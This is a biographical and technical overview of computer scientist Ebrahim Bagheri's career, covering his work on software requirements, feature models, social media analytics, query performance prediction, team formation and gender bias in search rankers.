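# Ebrahim Bagheri: career and work on responsible AI

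## Who is Ebrahim Bagheri, and what did he work on first?

Ebrahim Bagheri is a computer scientist and a professor in the Faculty of Information at the University of Toronto, where he directs the PhD programme. He also co-directs a project on protecting courts from AI-generated evidence at CIFAR, a Canadian research institute. He began in software engineering, where he used logic to work out what a program should do when the people paying for it want incompatible things.

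His faculty's page at the University of Toronto, *Ebrahim Bagheri*, describes his focus as "efficient and responsible information retrieval methods". Information retrieval is the study of how systems find and rank documents that answer a query, as search engines do. Responsible AI is research and training intended to make AI systems fair, transparent and accountable to the people they affect. An older interest of his is the semantic web, a set of methods for attaching machine-readable meaning to data so that software can link it and reason over it. An ordinary web page might contain the words "Fredericton, New Brunswick". A semantic version also records that Fredericton is a city in the province of New Brunswick, so a program looking for cities in that province will find it.

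Much of the funding for Bagheri's work comes from the Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council of Canada (NSERC), a federal agency. He later held a Canada Research Chair and an Industrial Research Chair at Toronto Metropolitan University, which was called Ryerson University until 2022. A Canada Research Chair is a federally funded post that a university gives to a selected researcher for a fixed, renewable term. NSERC and a company share the cost of an Industrial Research Chair.

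### Education and posts before August 2012

The dates come mainly from an undated profile, *Dr. Ebrahim Bagheri*, on the website of Ferdowsi University of Mashhad in Iran. According to that profile, Bagheri received his PhD from the Faculty of Computer Science at the University of New Brunswick in February 2009. From 2009 to 2011 he was on the research staff of the National Research Council, the federal government's research organisation, at its Institute for Information Technology in Fredericton. He was a visiting professor at the University of British Columbia from 2011 to 2012, and started at Ryerson as an assistant professor in August 2012.

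CIFAR's *Ebrahim Bagheri* and Toronto Metropolitan University's *Ebrahim Bagheri* both list his doctorate but give no details of any earlier study. In 2005 Bagheri, Naghibzadeh and Kahani published *A Novel Resource Dissemination and Discovery Model for Pervasive Environments*, on pervasive computing, in which scattered machines pool their resources so that everything looks local to the user. Bagheri and Deldari's *Dejong Function Optimization by Means of a Parallel Approach*, on a search method that imitates natural selection, followed a year later. A further article on pervasive computing, Bagheri and Naghibzadeh's *A New Approach to Resource Discovery and Dissemination for Pervasive Computing Environments*, lists Bagheri at New Brunswick and Naghibzadeh at Ferdowsi, in Mashhad. Bagheri quite likely studied at Ferdowsi before moving to Canada, but writing papers with a professor there doesn't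 establish that he held a Ferdowsi degree.

The sources also differ slightly on when Bagheri was affiliated with Athabasca University, a distance-teaching university in Alberta. The Ferdowsi profile mentions affiliate positions there and at New Brunswick only alongside the job at Ryerson. The Athabasca connection must be older, because *A Model for the Integration of Prioritized Knowledge Bases* (Bagheri and Ghorbani, 2010) already gave Athabasca's School of Computing and Information Systems as Bagheri's address. A 2011 paper lists both Athabasca and the National Research Council, so the two affiliations evidently overlapped, but it is unclear when the Athabasca one began. The paper places the council in Ottawa, while the profile places it in Fredericton. The council has its headquarters in Ottawa, so the paper probably used that address and does not indicate a second posting.

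### Requirements that contradict each other

At New Brunswick, Bagheri wrote regularly with Ali Ghorbani, a computer scientist there, and the two were still publishing together in 2022. Their early work dealt with a problem that arises before coding starts, when several analysts each describe the system a client wants from a different angle and the descriptions don't match. In *Experiences on the Belief-Theoretic Integration of Para-consistent Conceptual Models*, Bagheri and Ghorbani (2008) noted that having many analysts makes the description richer but also adds uncertainty, since people are more sure of some things than of others.

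Bagheri and Ghorbani wanted to use that uncertainty when merging the descriptions. If analysts record their doubts, there is some basis for deciding whose opinion should give way. In *Towards a Belief-Theoretic Model for Collaborative Conceptual Model Development*, they therefore formalized both how uncertain an opinion is and how reliable the expert behind it is.

In a 2010 article on a "belief integration game", Bagheri and Ghorbani applied this to "non-canonical" software specifications, meaning sets of requirements that are inconsistent, vague or incomplete. They translate each party's requirements into a list of annotated logical statements, then check whether the list is incomplete, incoherent or inconsistent. The check uses closed-world reasoning, which treats anything the list does not state as false. An older Toronto Metropolitan University profile, *Ebrahim Bagheri*, includes the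 article among four selected papers.

The game then runs in rounds of negotiation. One function chooses among the competing lists, and a second revises what the first has chosen. For example, a sales team's list for a new phone might require a camera while a security team's list forbids one. In belief negotiation models of this general kind, as Bagheri and Ghorbani explain in their other 2010 paper, the first function picks the weakest set of beliefs and the second removes the least valuable information from it. If the security team was only half convinced of its ban, the ban would be removed. The rounds end with consistent lists, which the analysts can combine into one set that Bagheri and Ghorbani describe as a fair representative of them all.

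Its fairness depends on the annotations. A rule that makes the weaker belief yield will reward anyone who overstates their confidence, and a record of each expert's reliability only helps if somebody can judge reliability independently. Consistency may also be too narrow a goal. Mu, Hong and colleagues argue in *From inconsistency handling to non-canonical requirements management* that maintaining consistency alone often leaves other defects, such as gaps, vague statements and redundant ones. Removing the camera ban resolves the conflict over the phone, but it may also remove the only mention of security. Bagheri and Ghorbani check for incompleteness as well as inconsistency, which partly addresses this concern, but the game itself is designed to remove inconsistencies.

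Researchers still use games for this sort of problem, sometimes for other purposes. Bagheri and Ghorbani wanted a compromise between people, while *A Game-Theoretic Perspective on Inconsistency Handling* uses a game to measure how much effort consistency takes. In that game, one player asks questions to isolate a single consistent set of statements, and an opponent tries to prevent it.

### Product lines and feature models

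Bagheri then moved from single programs to software product lines, which are families of programs built from shared parts. He did most of this work with Dragan Gašević of Athabasca University. The makers of a product line describe it with a feature model, a tree of the choices they permit. Some features are mandatory, some are optional, and others come in groups from which the buyer takes exactly one, or at least one.

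A family of phones with an optional camera, optional GPS and a choice of three screens has $2 \times 2 \times 3 = 12$ variants. If the camera requires the best screen, the $2 \times 3 = 6$ variants without a camera remain, but phones with a camera can differ only in whether they have GPS, which leaves 2. The total drops to 8. Engineers call a rule like this an integrity constraint. It links features in different branches of the tree, usually by making one require or exclude another.

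People can work through eight phones without a computer, but thirty independent optional features give $2^{30}$ variants, more than a billion, and industrial models can be very large. At that size, no group of experts can track how each choice affects all the others.

A badly designed feature model also does more damage than a badly designed program, because every product in the family inherits its faults. In *Assessing the maintainability of software product line feature models using structural metrics* (2011), Bagheri and Gašević therefore looked for a way to detect problems early from the model's structure alone. Their measures include the number of features, the depth of the tree, the number of constraints that cut across it and the number of valid configurations. The phone model has seven features (counting the root and the heading "screen"), two levels below the root, one constraint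 and eight valid configurations.

Bagheri and Gašević then ran a controlled experiment to see whether such numbers predict how easily people can analyse, change and understand a model, which are three parts of maintainability. Some of the measures correlated significantly with the participants' judgements, and they concluded that useful prediction models could be built from them. Such models could provide a quick check at the design stage. However, the experiment tested how maintainable a model seemed to participants, which may differ from how long engineers later spend changing it.

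Other researchers have since worked on the same question with much more data and less human judgement. Silva, Bezerra and colleagues (2020), in *Classifying Feature Models Maintainability based on Machine Learning Algorithms*, calculated 15 measures for 326 feature models, clustered the models with an algorithm and used thresholds to rate each cluster. This method can handle more models, but it relies on thresholds where the 2011 study relied on participants' opinions.

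### Choosing a product in stages

A feature model lists the possible features, and someone still has to choose among them. Czarnecki, Helsen and Eisenecker (2005), in *Staged configuration through specialization and multilevel configuration of feature models*, introduced the idea of choosing in stages, each of which selects some features and discards others until no choices remain. Bagheri and Gašević took up the idea with two researchers then working in Italy, Tommaso Di Noia of the Politecnico di Bari and Azzurra Ragone of the University of Trento. They presented a first version, *Configuring Software Product Line Feature Models*, at a conference in 2010 and published the journal article, *Formalizing interactive staged feature model configuration*, in 2012 (Bagheri, Di Noia and colleagues, 2012).

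They first distinguish hard constraints, which are features the product must have, from soft constraints, which are preferences the client can do without, such as "high speed is very important". Most earlier methods handled only hard constraints, so they couldn't help the client choose between two features that did the same job.

The software first looks for the permitted product that satisfies as many hard constraints as possible. Trying every combination would take far too long, so Bagheri and colleagues turn the problem into an integer linear programme, a standard form of optimisation with whole-number variables. Each feature becomes a variable that is 1 if the product has the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and each rule becomes an inequality.

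For the phone, let $c$ stand for the camera, $g$ for GPS and $s_1, s_2, s_3$ for the screens from cheapest to best. "The camera requires the best screen" means "no camera, or the best screen", which becomes

$$(1 - c) + s_3 \geq 1,$$

and the rule about screens is $s_1 + s_2 + s_3 = 1$. If a client demands a camera, GPS and the cheapest screen, the software maximises $c + g + s_1$. The best possible score is 2, because the camera rules out the cheap screen. The client sees which request has failed and can either accept the result or change the list and run it again.

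The method is also limited because the formula counts requests without weighing them. In this example, two different phones score 2: one has the camera, GPS and the best screen, and the other has GPS and the cheapest screen but no camera. The score doesn't show which one the client would prefer, so the client settles that in conversation with the software.

Soft constraints come into play for the features still open after this step. Experts annotate each feature with how well it serves certain "concerns", such as speed, cost or risk. Few experts can put an exact number on speed, so the annotations use fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to any degree between 0 and 1. The software then scores each open feature $f$ by comparing its annotation $U_{f,k}$ on each concern $k$ with the client's preference $P_k$ on the same concern:

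$$\mathrm{FIT}(f) = \bigoplus_{k} \left( P_k \otimes U_{f,k} \right).$$

Here $\otimes$ is a fuzzy "and", often the smaller of two degrees, and $\oplus$ is a fuzzy "or", often the larger. The last step reduces the result to a single number used to rank the features. The software recommends features in that order, skips any that would break a rule, and lets the client accept or refuse each one until the product is complete.

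These annotations draw on the semantic web's approach more than its tools. A plain feature model records that two features exist and that a product may contain either. The annotated model also records what each feature is good for, in a form that software can reason over. The semantic web applies the same basic idea to web pages. Other researchers had already expressed feature models in description logic, the kind of logic behind the semantic web's standard language for defining concepts. Bagheri and colleagues chose something simpler, ordinary true-or-false logic with numerical comparisons added, and built the fuzzy layer on top.

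Their worked example uses a standard test problem, a family of programs for analysing graphs, which are networks of points and links. The clients want graph colouring, weighted links, a check that every point can reach every other, and breadth-first search, one of two ways of moving through a graph. The check requires the other way, depth-first search, so the software drops breadth-first search and keeps the other three features. Two colouring methods remain, a slow one with better results and a fast approximate one. The clients care more about quality than speed, so the software recommends the slow one first.

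Czarnecki and others had earlier mined existing products to learn which features tend to appear together. Bagheri and colleagues object that this measures how likely a combination is, while the client cares about how desirable it is. Two features may have appeared together in many past products and still be wrong for the client's. The objection seems right, though nobody has to supply mined statistics by hand. The ranking Bagheri and colleagues propose depends on experts making true statements, such as "the brute force method is rather slow", about every feature that matters.

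Bagheri and colleagues prove that the selection made in the first step never breaks the rules of the feature model, and that no permitted selection satisfies more of the hard constraints. They also call the integer-programming version computationally efficient. That is a claim about practice, since integer programming is hard in the worst case, and the 2010 paper supports it by citing earlier work but reports no running times. The proofs don't cover the recommendations, whose quality depends on how accurate the experts' annotations are and how well clients describe what they want.

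## What did he build at Toronto Metropolitan University?

In the decade after he joined Ryerson, Bagheri moved from software design to social media and then to search. His feature-model software relied on experts' annotations, but his later systems learn from records of what people have written, searched for or worked on.

### Posts and awards

Bagheri rose from assistant professor to full professor of electrical, computer and biomedical engineering at Toronto Metropolitan University. According to the Ferdowsi profile, *Dr. Ebrahim Bagheri*, he first ran the computer engineering programme on an interim basis. He later became its director. He was still an engineering professor there in March 2024, when the university published *AI training and long-term industry collaboration bolstered by NSERC and Mitacs grants*. A September 2025 paper lists him at the University of Toronto, so he probably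 moved between those dates.

In 2016 Professional Engineers Ontario, which licenses engineers in the province, gave him its medal for young engineers. Its profile, *Ebrahim Bagheri, PhD, P.Eng*, also credits him with the knowledge and reasoning abilities of hitchBOT, a robot that hitchhiked across Canada in 18 rides. CIFAR's list of his awards includes the university's Sarwan Sahota Distinguished Scholar Award in 2022 and an associate editor award from *IEEE Transactions on Network Science and Engineering* in 2023. He is also an associate editor of *ACM Transactions on Intelligent Systems and Technology*, and in 2021 and 2022 he co-chaired one of the groups that evaluate applications for NSERC's Discovery Grants.

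Bagheri was also scientific co-director of Bridging Divides, the university's research programme on migration, and co-led its working group on equity, diversity and inclusion.

### The laboratory

Bagheri directed the Laboratory for Systems, Software and Semantics, or LS3. Its founding date is unclear, but Hossein Fani, one of his doctoral students, dates his time there from 2014. The lab described its field as software engineering, quality engineering, the semantic web and related work on structured knowledge. It also matched companies with academic experts and helped them get government funding. A later version of the lab's website lists semantic analysis, social behaviour, information retrieval and human-centred computing, but has no separate heading for software engineering.

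One of the lab's products, Denote, recognised positive and negative emotions in social media posts. The Government of Canada's *Social media analytics for early detection of foodborne disease* (2017) lists a federal grant of 25,000 dollars that Bagheri received in 2017 to look for signs of outbreaks in such posts.

Toronto Metropolitan University's profile credits him with more than 11 million dollars in research grants and more than 70 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. Some became assistant professors at Windsor, Guelph and Toronto Metropolitan, and others went to companies such as Microsoft, IBM and Thomson Reuters. The Bridging Divides profile gives higher totals of 15 million dollars and 85 highly qualified personnel (HQP). That term can include research assistants, so the headcounts aren't directly comparable.

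Several of these researchers kept working with him after they left. According to his CV (2025), Fani completed a doctorate at New Brunswick in 2020, co-supervised by Bagheri, with a dissertation on finding groups of like-minded users over time. He became an assistant professor at Windsor that July. Fattane Zarrinkalam, a graduate student who wrote many of the social media papers with them, is now at Guelph. Negar Arabzadeh, a student co-author in 2018, was at the University of California, Berkeley by 2025.

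It is hard to tell whether LS3 still operates as a research group. Its website still hosts papers that Bagheri published from his new university, and the site's feed was active in April 2026, but the latest news item dates from September 2023. A job advert dated August 2025 lists Bagheri and Morteza Zihayat as contacts, with applications going to Zihayat, which suggests some continuing work. But the advert still uses Ryerson email addresses, so its text may be older than its date.

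### The two research chairs

Bagheri became Canada Research Chair in Software and Semantic Computing in 2016, according to Professional Engineers Ontario. His work in that role included software that repairs itself while running. *The next level of social media analytics* (Yates, 2017) gives the example of an apartment rental website that combines listings with school ratings and crime rates. If the source of crime rates fails, the software finds another without human help.

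The chair still had its original title in November 2020, according to Toronto Metropolitan University's *NSERC Synergy Award for Innovation recognizes Ryerson researcher for outstanding achievements* (2020). By March 2024 he was Canada Research Chair in Social Information Retrieval. He held a Tier II chair, which lasts five years and a university can renew once, so the title probably changed with a renewal in about 2021.

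He took up the Industrial Research Chair in Social Media Analytics in 2017. NSERC, the university and the company Warranty Life supported it with 1.5 million dollars over five years. NSERC's description of the chair lists two main questions. The first was whether a model could predict the public's reaction to a product before its release. The second was whether people who favour a brand form hidden communities with shared traits that a company could use to tailor its offers.

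### The Warranty Life partnership

Warranty Life, based in British Columbia, manages protection plans that retailers sell with phones and other devices. Bagheri said the partnership began in 2010, while the university gave the year as 2011 in its 2024 announcement. Either way, it began before he arrived at Ryerson, so he must have brought it with him.

In 2017 Warranty Life was using consumer surveys to design protection plans that would satisfy customers without attracting too many claims. Bagheri told Yates that the goal was to make those surveys unnecessary. His software would use social media posts instead. According to Toronto Metropolitan University's *Building socio-analytical systems to determine user preferences and choices* (2017), it searched the posts for events such as a marriage, a birth or a change of career that might predict what somebody would buy. Using such events to sell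 warranties raises a privacy question, which the article doesn't discuss.

The partnership won a 2019 Synergy Award for Innovation, an NSERC prize for partnerships between universities and outside organisations. The award came with $200,000, which Bagheri planned to spend on separate research into predicting misinformation about products before their launch. The university credited the partnership with four patent applications and invention disclosures and with training 32 people. It also said that several major companies were using the technology, but didn't name them.

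Fani lists three US patents with Bagheri among the inventors: one on finding online communities over time (2021), one on detecting whether a device has a protective case (2023) and one on warranty analytics (2024). The abstract of *A System and Method for Protection Plans and Warranty Data Analytics* (European Patent Office, 2021) describes a server that answers questions using stored risk profiles and test data about devices with protective gear. At least some of the patented work therefore concerned the risk of damage to phones rather than what people write about them online.

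In March 2024 the university announced almost 3 million dollars for a new project with Warranty Life to make protection plans cheaper using knowledge graphs. A knowledge graph stores facts as entities and the labelled relations between them. It might record that a phone model uses a certain screen, that the screen costs 200 dollars to replace, and that a certain case reduces breakages.

These links matter most for a new phone with no claims history. Suppose an older phone with the same screen had a 10% chance of a broken screen each year. The link to that phone gives a first estimate of the expected cost before overheads, which is 10% of 200 dollars, or 20 dollars a year. If the graph also shows that the customer's case halves the risk, the estimate falls to 10 dollars. A table of past claims by model would have no data on the new phone. But the estimate is only as good as the links, since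 two phones with the same screen may break at different rates if their frames differ.

The 2024 project aimed to lower prices, but its announcement came too early to report any reductions. The plan included training places for 17 graduate students and three postdoctoral researchers. The partnership's documented results are its patents, its trainees and, according to the university, the companies using its technology. The university's announcements give no figures showing how accurately the software predicted demand, whether it replaced the surveys or whether customers paid less.

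### Predicting how well a search will go

Bagheri's work with Fani and Zarrinkalam included predicting which topics would interest Twitter users next. Search is a related problem, because the software must also work out what somebody wants from a few words. Search engines do this well for some queries and badly for others. Query performance prediction is the task of spotting the difficult queries in advance, so that a system could reword them, send them to a different search method or ask the user for more detail.

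Bigdeli, Ebrahimi and colleagues, in *Query Performance Prediction Using Neural Query Space Proximity* (2025), base their predictions on how similar queries did in the past. Bagheri, Arabzadeh and Zarrinkalam are among the co-authors. A fixed search system returns the same results each time it receives the same query, so its past score on that query is a perfect prediction. They extend this to queries that are merely close. A language model turns each query into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that queries with similar meanings have similar numbers. The software then finds past queries $q_i$ within a set distance of the new query $q$ and combines their known scores $M_{q_i}$:

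$$\hat{M}_q = \sum_i \frac{1}{1 + d(q, q_i)}\, M_{q_i}.$$

Here $d$ is the distance between two embeddings, so closer queries count for more. Suppose three past queries lie at distances 0, 0.25 and 1 and scored 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2. Their weights are 1, 0.8 and 0.5, and the formula gives $0.6 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 1.1$, which is impossible on a scale from 0 to 1. Dividing by the total weight, 2.3, would give 0.48, but the published formula omits this step. The omission matters less because the tests measure whether predictions rise and fall with the true scores, but it could still distort comparisons if some queries have many more neighbours than others.

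This version runs before the search engine has retrieved anything. A second version runs after the search and trains a language model to predict a query's score from the query itself, its neighbours with their scores, and the retrieved documents.

Bigdeli and colleagues built their store from more than 500,000 queries in MS MARCO, a standard collection with 8.8 million documents. They tested the predictions on 6,980 further queries from the collection and on three smaller sets of 43, 54 and 50 queries. They ranked the documents with BM25, a widely used search method that matches words. In a preliminary check on the largest set, they predicted each query's score from its ten nearest neighbours, and the errors were smaller when the neighbours were closer. They report that both versions predicted performance more accurately than the leading earlier methods in the main tests.

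The preliminary check supports the central idea but also shows where the method is weakest. A query about a sudden news event may have no close neighbour, and Bigdeli and colleagues accept that confidence should fall as neighbours become more distant. The method also needs a large store of past queries whose results people have judged. All four test sets are closely tied to MS MARCO, so they give little evidence of how well the method would work for a company whose users search for very different things.

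Arabzadeh and Bagheri had earlier tried an approach that doesn't look up past queries. In *Noisy Perturbations for Estimating Query Difficulty in Dense Retrievers*, Arabzadeh, Hamidi Rad and colleagues (2023) add small random changes to a query's embedding and compare the search results before and after. If a slight change produces a very different list, the query is probably difficult. They designed the method for dense retrievers, which search by comparing embeddings, and report consistent improvements over earlier methods on the same four query sets.

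### Choosing a team of experts

Bagheri also worked on finding teams whose combined skills suit a project. His collaborators included Radin Hamidi Rad and Mehdi Kargar at Toronto Metropolitan, Jaroslaw Szlichta at York University, and Fani. The usual approach, to which Kargar had contributed, was to search a network of past collaborators for a closely connected group with all the required skills. Such searches become slow on large networks, so researchers use shortcuts that may miss the best team.

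Hamidi Rad, Fani and colleagues (2023), in *A Variational Neural Architecture for Skill-based Team Formation*, train a neural network on past teams instead. During training, the network receives the skills a project needed and the experts who worked on it, and learns to give those experts high scores. For a new project, it receives only the skills, scores every expert and proposes the highest-scoring ones. A user can also enter one or two required members and let the network suggest the rest.

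The main difficulty is that most experts have worked on very few teams, so an ordinary network tends to favour the few who appear often. Hamidi Rad and colleagues use a variational Bayesian network, in which each internal weight is a range of plausible values with a mean and a variance. Training minimises

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\Theta)\,\|\,p(\Theta)\big) - \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(T \mid \Theta)\big],$$

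where $\Theta$ stands for the weights, $q$ for the learned distribution over them, $p(\Theta)$ for the starting assumption and $T$ for the past teams. The first term penalises weights that stray far from the starting assumption, and the second rewards weights that make the observed teams likely. With only a few examples of an expert's work, the penalty discourages the network from drawing strong conclusions.

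They tested the network on two collections. In DBLP, a database of computer science publications, each paper's authors counted as a team, and 2,000 keywords from paper titles served as skills. In the other, from the video game Dota2, the five winning players counted as a team, and the characters they chose served as skills. Hamidi Rad and colleagues report that the network outperformed a range of earlier methods, both in recovering the real teams and on three measures of how productive and functional a proposed team might be.

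However, they define the best team as one that actually existed. The objection that Bagheri and his co-authors raised in 2012 to mining past products for software features also applies here. Two researchers may have written a paper together because they shared an office, while a better pair never met. The Dota2 data partly avoids this problem because those teams won, and the extra measures of quality also help. Neither shows that a newly proposed team would outperform the one people would have chosen.

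Fani has continued this research at Windsor. In *Translative Neural Team Recommendation*, Thang, Hosseini and Fani (2025) argue that networks that score experts this way still don't perform well enough, even with adjustments to their training. The paper treats the problem more like translation, with a sequence of skills as the input and a sequence of experts as the output.

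## How did he come to responsible AI, and what does he say about it?

Bagheri came to responsible AI through his work on search. In 2021 he and his colleagues published studies of gender bias in search results, and that September he launched a programme to train students in responsible AI. His dated interviews on the subject are from 2023.

He did the bias research mainly with Negar Arabzadeh, fellow Toronto Metropolitan professor Morteza Zihayat, and two students at the university, Amin Bigdeli and Shirin Seyedsalehi. Bigdeli's master's thesis was *Exploration and Mitigation of Stereotypical Gender Biases in Information Retrieval Systems* (2021), and Seyedsalehi earned a doctorate with *Mitigating Gender Bias in Neural Retrieval Systems* (2025).

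### Measuring gender bias in search results

The query "how important is a governor?" doesn't mention gender. But if most of the top results describe governors as men, the search engine may reinforce the idea that governing is a man's job.

Bagheri's group relies heavily on a measure of this bias that Navid Rekabsaz and Markus Schedl introduced in 2020. *Understanding and Mitigating Gender Bias in Information Retrieval Systems* (Seyedsalehi, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2024), a book-length survey that Bagheri and Zihayat co-wrote, explains the measure in detail. The survey appeared in *Foundations and Trends in Information Retrieval* in 2025 and shares its title with a conference tutorial that Bigdeli, Arabzadeh and colleagues gave in 2023.

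The measure uses two lists of words, such as "he", "man" and "him" for men and "she", "woman" and "her" for women. In the simpler version, $m_i$ is 1 if the result in position $i$ contains any male word and 0 if it doesn't, and $f_i$ does the same for female words. The bias of the first $t$ results is

$$B_t = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\left(m_i - f_i\right).$$

Suppose a search returns five pages. The first, second and fourth contain a male word, and the fourth also contains a female one. Then $B_5 = 3/5 - 1/5 = 0.4$. A positive score means the results lean male, and a negative score means they lean female. Researchers average the scores over many queries. A more detailed version uses the logarithm of how often each word occurs, so a page that repeats "he" throughout counts for more than a page that uses it twice.

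$B_t$ ignores the order of the results, although people focus most on the top ones. A variant therefore averages the scores for the first result, the first two, the first three and so on. It gives about 0.71 in this example and 0.13 with the same five pages in reverse order, while $B_5$ is 0.4 in both cases.

Opposite biases can cancel out in both versions, so a page about male surgeons and a page about female nurses give a combined score of zero. In 2021 Rekabsaz and other colleagues introduced a measure that avoids this by scoring each page for neutrality. A page scores 1 if it has few gendered words or an even balance of them, and 0 if all its gendered words refer to one gender.

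The choice of measure may affect the conclusions. Rekabsaz and Schedl tested 1,765 neutral queries and found that every search method returned results that leaned male. The lean was stronger for neural rankers, which order documents with a neural network, than for BM25, an older word-matching method. In the 2021 study, which applied the neutrality measure to 215 queries for which biased results would be socially harmful, neural rankers scored as fairer than BM25. Seyedsalehi and colleagues report both results but conclude that neural methods tend to increase bias. The two studies used different queries as well as different measures, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but the evidence is more mixed than that conclusion suggests.

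### Where the bias comes from

Neural rankers learn from relevance judgements, records of which documents people consider good answers to particular queries. In *Exploring Gender Biases in Information Retrieval Relevance Judgement Datasets* (2021), Bigdeli, Arabzadeh and colleagues looked for gender bias in these records, which they believed nobody had done before.

They first trained a language model on 3,709 queries that people had labelled as female, male or neutral. It chose the right label about 86% of the time in tests. They used it to label 51,827 queries from MS MARCO, and it classed 48,200 as neutral, 2,222 as male and 1,405 as female. To compare equal groups, they kept 1,405 queries of each kind. They ran the documents relevant to these queries through Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count, a program that counts words associated with emotions, ways of thinking and motives.

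Documents for female queries contained more anxious and sad language, while documents for male queries contained more angry language. The male group also scored higher on achievement, power and affiliation, and the female group on reward and avoiding risk. Some results didn't fit a simple stereotype. For example, the female group scored higher on the language of reasoning, and the groups hardly differed in positive emotion. The paper presents the differences in charts and reports no significance tests.

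The labels may also contain more errors than the 86% suggests, because neutral queries are so common in MS MARCO. If the model wrongly marked just 1% of about 48,000 neutral queries as female, about 480 of the 1,405 queries labelled female would be errors. Bigdeli and colleagues did check that documents for female queries mostly used female words, which suggests the labels were broadly right.

It is harder to tell whether the differences amount to bias. Male and female queries often concern different subjects, and a good answer about complications in pregnancy will probably use more anxious language than a good answer about a medieval king. Bigdeli and colleagues argue that relevance judgements shouldn't differ significantly in these ways, whatever the cause. That seems too strict, since removing every difference could mean removing good answers.

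A better test would change only the gender in a document, as Klara Krieg and colleagues did in a 2022 experiment that Seyedsalehi and colleagues describe in their survey. Fifty people rated how well documents answered a query, and each document had a male and a female version. The participants tended to rate relevant documents higher when the gender fitted the stereotype, but the differences were small and mostly not statistically significant. With so few participants, the experiment can't rule out a modest bias among people who make relevance judgements, but it does suggest that differences in subject matter could explain much of what Bigdeli and colleagues found.

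Search software can also introduce gendered words, because some systems expand a short query with words from the first documents they find. In another 2021 study, Bigdeli and colleagues found that such a system added "she", "mother" and "her" to the query "Cult Lifestyles", and "he" to a query about American Muslim schools. The expanded queries returned more biased results.

Seyedsalehi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2022) studied whether searches about women work less well, which would be a more direct harm. They found that male queries were more closely associated with their relevant documents, so neural rankers learned to answer them more easily. Balancing the relevance judgements narrowed the gap without reducing overall performance. This finding is easier to interpret than the differences in emotional language, because people searching for information about either gender want good answers.

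### Training search engines to be less biased

A neural ranker usually trains on a query with one relevant document and some irrelevant ones, and learns to score the relevant document higher. In *A Light-weight Strategy for Restraining Gender Biases in Neural Rankers*, Bigdeli, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2022) changed only the choice of irrelevant documents. They included some with strong gender bias, so the ranker learned to score such documents low. In the governor example, a page that presented the job as a male occupation fell from second place to 88th. The method also made the top ten results fairer on two sets of neutral queries.

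SeyedSalehi, Bigdeli and colleagues, in *Bias-aware Fair Neural Ranking for Addressing Stereotypical Gender Biases*, instead added a penalty to the quantity that training tries to minimise. For a query $q$, a relevant document $d^+$ and an irrelevant document $d^-$, that quantity is

$$\max\left(0,\; a - \Phi(q,d^+) + \Phi(q,d^-) + \Psi(d^-)\right).$$

Here $\Phi$ is the ranker's score for a document, $\Psi$ is the document's gender bias, and $a$ is the margin by which the relevant document should outscore the irrelevant one. Suppose the margin is 1, the relevant document scores 3 and the irrelevant one scores 1.5. Without the bias penalty, the formula gives $\max(0, -0.5) = 0$, so training does not adjust the scores. If the irrelevant document has a bias of 0.8, the result becomes 0.3, and training widens the gap between the two scores.

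SeyedSalehi and colleagues apply the penalty only to irrelevant documents, because penalising relevant ones could make search less accurate. They report that the method reduced bias with three different language models and matched or exceeded the accuracy of existing methods. But the ranker might learn to mark down gendered words in general, which would harm searches about pregnancy or prostate cancer. The bias tests used gender-neutral queries, so they couldn't detect this problem.

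A year later, the group changed the training data instead of the formula. In *De-Biasing Relevance Judgements for Fair Ranking*, Bigdeli, Arabzadeh and colleagues used a language model to write a query for each document, then sorted the queries by gender. They paired each male query with a female query whose document had a similar psychological profile, and added the pairs to the training data. This reduced the differences between results for male and female queries, as well as bias for neutral queries. Accuracy fell slightly when they used a larger share of balanced data.

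All these results depend on how well the measures capture bias. Bagheri co-authored *On the Characteristics of Ranking-based Gender Bias Measures* (Klasnja, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2022), which tested several of them. Klasnja and colleagues removed some words from the lists and found that even slight changes noticeably altered the measured bias. They concluded that existing measures may not be consistent or robust.

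That conclusion weakens the case for the group's own training methods. A ranker can improve its score by moving pages with "he" or "she" down the list, even if the pages that replace them express the same stereotypes in other words. A ranker that looks fair with one word list may also look less fair with another. The experiments show that training can change how rankers treat gendered words, but they provide weaker evidence that users see fewer stereotypes.

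### Gender beyond two categories

Another objection is that the lists leave out anyone who isn't a man or a woman. Pinney, Raj and colleagues (2023), in *Much Ado About Gender*, reviewed 598 papers from 2017 to 2021 on search and recommendation systems. Most of those that used gender as a variable treated it as binary, and some did so after acknowledging that it isn't. Pinney and colleagues object partly because such choices can harm people whose gender a system records wrongly or can't record at all.

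The objection clearly applies to the 2021 study of relevance judgements. Bigdeli and colleagues removed the 41 queries labelled "other or multiple genders" from the original data because there were too few to train a classifier. That was a reasonable technical decision, but it meant that the study's findings don't cover those queries.

Seyedsalehi and colleagues largely accept the objection. They include a chapter on sex and gender and describe their word-based definition as a measurable starting point that risks oversimplifying gender. They call for data that includes non-binary people and for research on how gender bias interacts with bias about race or class. Zack Marshall, then at the University of Calgary, co-wrote the survey and had already worked with Bagheri on the training programme.

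Adding a third word list wouldn't solve the problem. "They" can refer to one non-binary person, but it usually refers to a group or to someone whose gender is unknown, so a simple count would be of little use. The method also depends on English pronouns. Seyedsalehi and colleagues note that it mostly doesn't work in languages without gendered words.

### What newer research adds

*A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models* (Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff, August 2026) examined how gender affects the internal workings of a search model. The study used 118 neutral queries, each with one relevant and one irrelevant document in male, female and neutral versions. Because the versions were otherwise almost identical, differences in subject matter couldn't explain differences in score.

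They studied five dense retrievers, which rely on embeddings. To find where gender mattered, they ran a model on two versions of a document, copied some of its internal values from one run into the other and checked whether the score changed. The difference was already present in the embeddings of individual words, before the model processed their context. In most of the models, a few attention heads (components that move information between the words of a text) near the end then carried it forward. The same heads also helped match words in the document with words in the query.

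This overlap could explain why reducing bias sometimes makes a search less accurate, because changing how these heads handle gender may also change how they recognise a good answer. Chen and colleagues cite the training methods from Bagheri's group among those that can require a lot of computation or reduce accuracy to improve fairness, but they don't test the group's methods directly.

They also tried to change the models' behaviour without retraining, using a sample of 100 documents. Adjusting the word embeddings towards either gender reduced the gap between male and female versions, so the adjustment may simply have added noise. Adjusting the attention heads did shift the scores in the intended direction. Chen and colleagues don't say how much difference between versions would be acceptable. They also accept that gender should affect some searches, such as those about ovarian cancer, which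 is more sensible than trying to remove every difference.

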